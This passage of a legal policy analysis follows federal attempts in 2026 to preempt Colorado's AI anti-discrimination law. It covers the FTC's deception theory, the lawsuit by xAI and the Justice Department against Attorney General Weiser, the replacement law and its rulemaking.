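Some supporters of preemption also doubted that the FCC could override state AI laws. Lawrence Spiwak, whom Bullock described as a staunch supporter, studied the precedents and concluded that the agency was "highly unlikely" to succeed.

On January 15, 2026, Colorado and 18 other states made much the same case in a parallel FCC proceeding on wireless networks. In that proceeding, the FCC had also cited a provision about where companies may put wireless facilities, and had asked the public for "legal theories" that would give it authority over state AI laws. In their *Reply Comments* (2026), California, Colorado and the other states took the request as a sign that Congress had given the FCC no such authority. That may be unfair, because agencies routinely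 ask for comment on their authority, but proposing preemption and asking others to find the legal basis is unusual. It is unclear whether the FCC has since ruled on AI laws in either proceeding.

### The FTC and deceptive AI

The FTC published its theory on July 1, 2026, almost four months after Trump's deadline, in its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comment on the statement, which relies on section 5 of the FTC Act. That section prohibits deceptive business practices.

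The FTC reasoned that AI companies tell customers, directly and by implication, that their systems aim for the best and most accurate answer. A company that secretly steers its system toward another goal therefore deceives them, and it cannot use a state law as an excuse. Ordinary errors caused by the technology's limits do not count as deception. A company can avoid liability by disclosing the steering, but a line buried in the terms of service may not be enough, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026).

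Colorado was the FTC's main example. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) wrote that the Colorado AI Act "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models" for the state's ideological ends. According to Arnold & Porter, the commissioners acknowledged in the statement itself that Colorado had repealed the Act, but raised a similar concern about the replacement law because a developer might be liable for discrimination resulting from a customer's use of its product.

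Weiser and 20 other attorneys general, all Democrats, replied on July 31 in a letter from the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026). They argued that no AI model is neutral to begin with, since developers choose the training data and adjust the results. Many developers already block answers that would help someone build a weapon, and nobody calls that deception. Customers also expect products to comply with the law. For example, an employer buying a hiring tool presumably doesn't want one that illegally rejects older applicants.

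The attorneys general's argument is persuasive about unlawful bias, but they overstate it when they say that none of these adjustments reduces accuracy, since a cautious developer might drop a useful input. In that case, the question for the FTC is whether anyone was misled.

The attorneys general stressed that the FTC Act contains no clause expressly preempting state law, which the FTC concedes. They added that only Congress or the courts can decide that a state law is preempted, so the FTC cannot do so through a policy statement.

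Even without an express preemption clause, federal law overrides state law when a company cannot obey both, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. If Colorado required companies to lie to their customers, section 5 of the FTC Act would very probably override that requirement.

But Colorado did not require that. The maker of the hospital's ranking tool could have complied with both laws by removing an input to reduce the gap between men and women and telling the hospital prominently that it had done so. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) makes the same point about disclosure. Moriarty is a former adviser to Lina Khan, President Biden's FTC chair, but critics with other politics agree with him on this. The International Center for Law & Economics, which is generally skeptical of regulation, told the FTC that state AI laws generally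 don't make it impossible to comply with the FTC Act.

The remaining argument is that Colorado's law is an obstacle to the purposes of the FTC Act. Arnold & Porter suggested the FTC could say that the law pushes developers into changes too technical or numerous to explain properly to users. This is the best version of the FTC's case, but it is weak. The FTC would need evidence that developers were making such changes and could not disclose them, and nobody had complied with Colorado's law because it never took effect. The Supreme Court has also narrowed this kind of preemption. Moriarty noted that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called it "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. In the statement, the FTC wrote only that state law is preempted "to the extent it conflicts" with a federal regulatory scheme, which is true of any state law.

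The FTC has not used its stronger tool here, a formal rule against a widespread deceptive practice. Such a rule can override conflicting state laws, as IAPP's *A view from DC* pointed out. But *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* (Jung, 2026) says the FTC would have to show that the practice was prevalent and go through several rounds of comment and probably hearings, which could take years.

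As of December 6, 2026, the FTC did not appear to have adopted the statement. Even if it did, Colorado could still enforce its replacement law, because a policy statement does not bind states or courts. The statement would pose a greater risk to companies, because the FTC could sue a developer that changed its product to comply with Colorado's law without telling its customers.

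## The xAI and Justice Department lawsuit against Weiser

On April 9, 2026, xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the chatbot Grok, sued Weiser in federal court in Denver to stop him from enforcing the Colorado AI Act, which was due to take effect on June 30. The Justice Department joined on xAI's side on April 24, in the Trump administration's most direct attack on the law. This was the administration's first use of litigation to limit state regulation of AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Also on April 24, all three parties asked the court to put the case on hold.

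### How the Justice Department got in

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) runs to 75 pages and makes six constitutional claims. xAI said the Act would cover Grok because employers can use it to screen résumés and mortgage brokers can use it to process applications. It also quoted Weiser, who had called the law "really problematic" in August 2025.

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the United States join any equal protection case that the US Attorney General certifies as important to the public. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche signed the certificate, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico let the Justice Department join the case the same day. Weiser did not oppose the request, and opposing it would have achieved little.

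That right to join covers only equal protection cases, which may be why the department made no other claim. Trump's order had suggested suing over interstate commerce or federal preemption. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the department's press statement also did not mention the AI Litigation Task Force.

Weiser's office told The Colorado Sun that it had "no comment" on the case. He had filed no answer or brief on the merits by November 16, the date of the last docket update in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The best responses to the claims therefore come from earlier court decisions and the text of the Act, and Weiser might not make all of them.

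### xAI's claims

xAI's main claim is about free speech. It argues that choosing training data, writing a model's instructions and limiting its output are editorial judgments protected by the First Amendment, according to Cole, in *Trump’s DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*, an article for the conservative site Rocky Mountain Voice. On this view, Colorado was compelling xAI to rebuild Grok around the state's opinions on race. xAI relied partly on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples.

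But the Act regulated decisions about people. A developer's duty of care covered discrimination arising from a system's intended and contracted uses. Nobody's job or loan would depend on Grok's answer to a student's question about the history of segregation. If the Denver hospital group used Grok to rank applicants, however, the ranking would be part of a hiring decision. States can ban discrimination in hiring even when employers carry it out with words. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court gave the example of an employer that has to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only".

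xAI has a better argument against the Act's disclosure duties. States can usually require businesses to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about their products, such as the kinds of data used to train a model. A statement about a product's risk of "algorithmic discrimination" is more contestable. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made X, another Musk company, report how it moderated hate speech. xAI did worse with its own challenge to a California law on training data. A judge refused to block that law in March 2026 and faulted xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI appealed.

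Weiser has come closest to answering the speech claim in the July letter he signed to the FTC, which argues that no AI model is neutral. That argument helps rebut xAI's complaint that Colorado would corrupt a disinterested search for truth, but it also gives some support to xAI's claim that building a model involves editorial choices.

xAI also called the Act too vague to obey. It said that lawmakers had not adequately defined terms such as "algorithmic discrimination" and "historical discrimination" and had left their meaning to the official who would enforce them. Courts tolerate a fair amount of imprecision in business regulation that carries only civil penalties, and "reasonable care" is the ordinary standard in negligence suits. The Act tied algorithmic discrimination to existing law with the word "unlawful", though it left "historical discrimination" undefined. The rules that Weiser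 had postponed could have cleared up some of this. With less than 12 weeks until the start date, companies had reason to complain, even if the Act was clear enough to be constitutional.

xAI's objection to the Act's geographic reach relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that limits how far states may burden trade with one another even when Congress has passed no law. The Act protected any Colorado resident, wherever a company built or used the AI system, and xAI has no office in the state. But in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms were elsewhere. A company that sells in a state generally has to follow its rules, and xAI told the court that it has customers in Colorado.

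xAI's best example might be a Colorado resident who applies for a job in Dallas with a hospital chain that also runs a clinic in Denver. A judge who thought the Act went too far in that situation could block that application and leave the rest of the Act in force. xAI also argued that the Act's burden on interstate commerce far outweighed its local benefits. Weiser's own warnings about a costly patchwork would be useful evidence for that argument, though courts seldom strike down a law on this ground.

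### The equal protection claims

The Justice Department (2026) argued that the Act violated equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact and by exempting some efforts to increase diversity.

The more ambitious argument concerns disparate impact. The department says that a developer afraid of liability would adjust its system until the results for each group matched, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". It also objects that companies would have to do this before any court had found a disparity unlawful, but any duty to prevent harm requires action before a verdict.

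The department can draw on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had thrown out a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did much better than Black candidates, and the Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against those who passed. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately that the Court would one day have to decide whether disparate-impact laws are compatible with equal protection.

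The Court left that question open in *Ricci*, which it decided under the federal employment statute. In 2015 it allowed disparate-impact suits under the Fair Housing Act but warned against remedies that amount to quotas. Employers have faced disparate-impact liability under federal law since 1971, and the department's argument would endanger that law too. Trump might welcome that, since in April 2025 he ordered federal agencies to make enforcing disparate-impact rules a lower priority.

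Whether closing the gap involves discrimination also depends on how a company does it. In the hospital example, adding points to every woman's score would treat applicants differently by sex, but dropping the preference for an unbroken work history would still apply one rule to everyone. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld a Virginia high school's race-neutral admissions rules, which officials had adopted partly to diversify its classes, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Uncertainty about which gaps are lawful might still push a company to aim for equal numbers, but that pressure is much weaker than a requirement to discriminate.

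The objection to the diversity exemption, which xAI also makes, is closer to the Supreme Court's past rulings. The Court ended race-conscious college admissions in 2023. In 1989 it had held that a city must point to specific past discrimination before favoring minority contractors. The department says Colorado has no evidence of such discrimination in the young AI industry.

However, xAI's description of the exemption omitted that it was limited to systems used solely for "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool". The hospital group could have used AI to find more colleges at which to advertise jobs, but the exemption didn't cover choosing among applicants. An employer that chose by race would still have violated federal law.

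A judge might still have found the exemption too broad, since a bank could have used it to seek out customers of one race. But Colorado courts try to save the valid parts of a statute, so the judge would probably have struck the exemption and kept the duties. This was the department's more likely way to win, and it would have changed the Act very little.

### What Weiser agreed to

In the April 24 joint motion, Weiser repeated that he would wait for the legislative session to end before writing rules and added that he did not intend to enforce the Act or any replacement until the rules were finished, according to StateScoop's *Colorado attorney general to delay enforcing AI law after xAI lawsuit* (2026). Legislators had less than three weeks left and had not introduced a bill.

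Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the motion on April 27. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) gives xAI 28 days after Weiser adopts final rules to request a preliminary injunction. The court has no deadline for ruling on that request. Weiser may not investigate or pursue any violation that occurs before the ruling or in the 14 days after it. The order also applies to any replacement law passed in the same session.

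If Weiser adopted the rules on December 15, 2026, xAI would have until January 12, 2027, to file its request. If the judge then ruled on March 31, the attorney general could pursue only violations from April 15 onward, although the replacement law takes effect on January 1. The attorney general could not pursue earlier violations even if xAI lost, because the order bars enforcement based on when a violation happened.

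Lawyers and reporters have disagreed about whom this protects. Cooper and colleagues, writing for the law firm Jenner & Block, described an agreement not to enforce the Act "against xAI". Bloomberg Government reported that the law would not be enforced at all until the ruling, and HR Dive (2026) also described a general stay. The order's wording favors the broader reading because it covers alleged violations of the law without limiting them to xAI's. According to the motion, Weiser also said that he did not intend to enforce the law against anyone before finishing the rules.

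The narrower reading is plausible, since only xAI sued and it asked for protection only for itself. Weiser's office has since written about enforcing the replacement law against other companies, and did not suggest that it would have to wait for the court. A company other than xAI would take a risk by relying on the order.

### The replacement law

Polis signed the replacement law (SB 26-189) on May 14, 17 days after the court order. The new law dropped the duty of reasonable care, the impact assessments and the mandatory risk-management programs, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026). Companies also no longer have to report discrimination risks to the attorney general, as Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* noted. The working group had already removed the diversity exemption from its draft in March, Cole reported.

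The law still requires developers to tell their customers about a system's intended uses, training data, and known limits and risks, according to Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Deployers must tell people beforehand that they use such a system. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain it and the system's role in it, according to The WBK Firm's *State Regulatory Developments*. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for human review.

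The Denver hospital group would owe a rejected applicant an explanation, but this law would not require the group or the developer to test for the gap between 40 and 28. Someone who thought the gap unlawful could still sue under existing discrimination law. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, explains that developer and deployer share liability according to fault in such suits under state law, and that until 2030 companies have 60 days to fix most violations before they face penalties.

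Weiser had asked for an exemption for start-ups, but the law applies to organizations of any size, including nonprofits, according to IAPP.

The Justice Department's two arguments are against provisions that no longer exist, so it would need a new argument against the replacement law. xAI can amend its complaint, and its objections to compelled disclosure and to rules for out-of-state companies could also apply to the new law. But the new duty to explain a rejected job application is much harder to challenge than the old duty to prevent discrimination.

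### Weiser's rules

The law requires the attorney general to adopt rules before January 1, 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. Weiser's office published draft rules on August 11 that also cover a new law on chatbot safety.

The office had to decide how much an AI system must contribute to a decision before the law applies. The law covers systems that "materially influence" a decision, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions of that phrase. The broader one counted an AI system's output unless its effect was trivial, while the narrower one required the output to be a substantial factor. If a hospital recruiter glanced at an AI tool's ranking of applicants but relied mainly on interviews, the broader definition would probably have covered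 the ranking, but the narrower one might not have.

Weiser's office chose the narrower definition in its revised draft of October 6. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, welcomed that choice on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. He objected that the draft still presumes that the tool influenced a decision whenever the decision-maker has seen its output and the decision matches it. A recruiter, he argued, may agree with the tool for independent reasons. That is true, but the hospital group can rebut the presumption by showing that its recruiter reviewed other substantial evidence, whereas a rejected applicant could hardly prove how the recruiter made the decision.

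Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups at the October 26 hearing pressed Weiser to revise the rules and complained about the tight schedule. EPIC's lawyer testified for stronger rules. Crenshaw wanted companies to have at least 12 months to comply after the rules were final. Weiser's office had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw replied that this promise does not bind future enforcement decisions.

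Weiser did not appear to have adopted final rules by December 6, 2026, so xAI's 28 days had apparently not begun. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket showed no activity after April except a lawyer's withdrawal on October 2.

### Retreat or sensible pause

Weiser had promised to take the administration to court, but on the day it took legal action against him, he agreed not to enforce Colorado's AI law. Cole called him "a defendant who stopped defending". Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil rights group, told StateScoop that the delay could leave Coloradans exposed to "real and documented harms".

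Minnesota Attorney General Keith Ellison fought xAI when it sued to block his state's ban on AI "nudification" tools. He opposed a preliminary injunction and argued that xAI was unlikely to win, according to his office's *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (2026). But Minnesota's law was about to take effect, and Ellison had no replacement law to wait for.

The pause was sensible for the original Act, which had not taken effect and which legislators repealed within three weeks. A full defense would have cost money and risked a ruling against disparate-impact laws in general, for a statute that Weiser himself wanted changed. He conceded none of the constitutional claims, and his earlier promise to sue had concerned federal money rather than the Act.

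Extending the pause to a replacement law that nobody had yet introduced is harder to justify. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), federal judges generally cannot issue injunctions that protect people who have not sued. If the plain reading of the order is correct, Weiser gave every company in Colorado a protection that xAI had not requested for them and probably could not have won. The practical loss may be small, because a new law takes time to work and most companies could fix a first violation without penalty. But a serious violation in early 2027 could go unpunished under this law even if the law is constitutional.

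Jena Griswold, Colorado's secretary of state, won the election for attorney general in November, according to Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold*. xAI sued Weiser in his official capacity, so Griswold will replace him as the defendant when she takes office in January 2027, and the order will bind her too. She could ask the court to limit the order to xAI, which would let her enforce the replacement law against everyone else.
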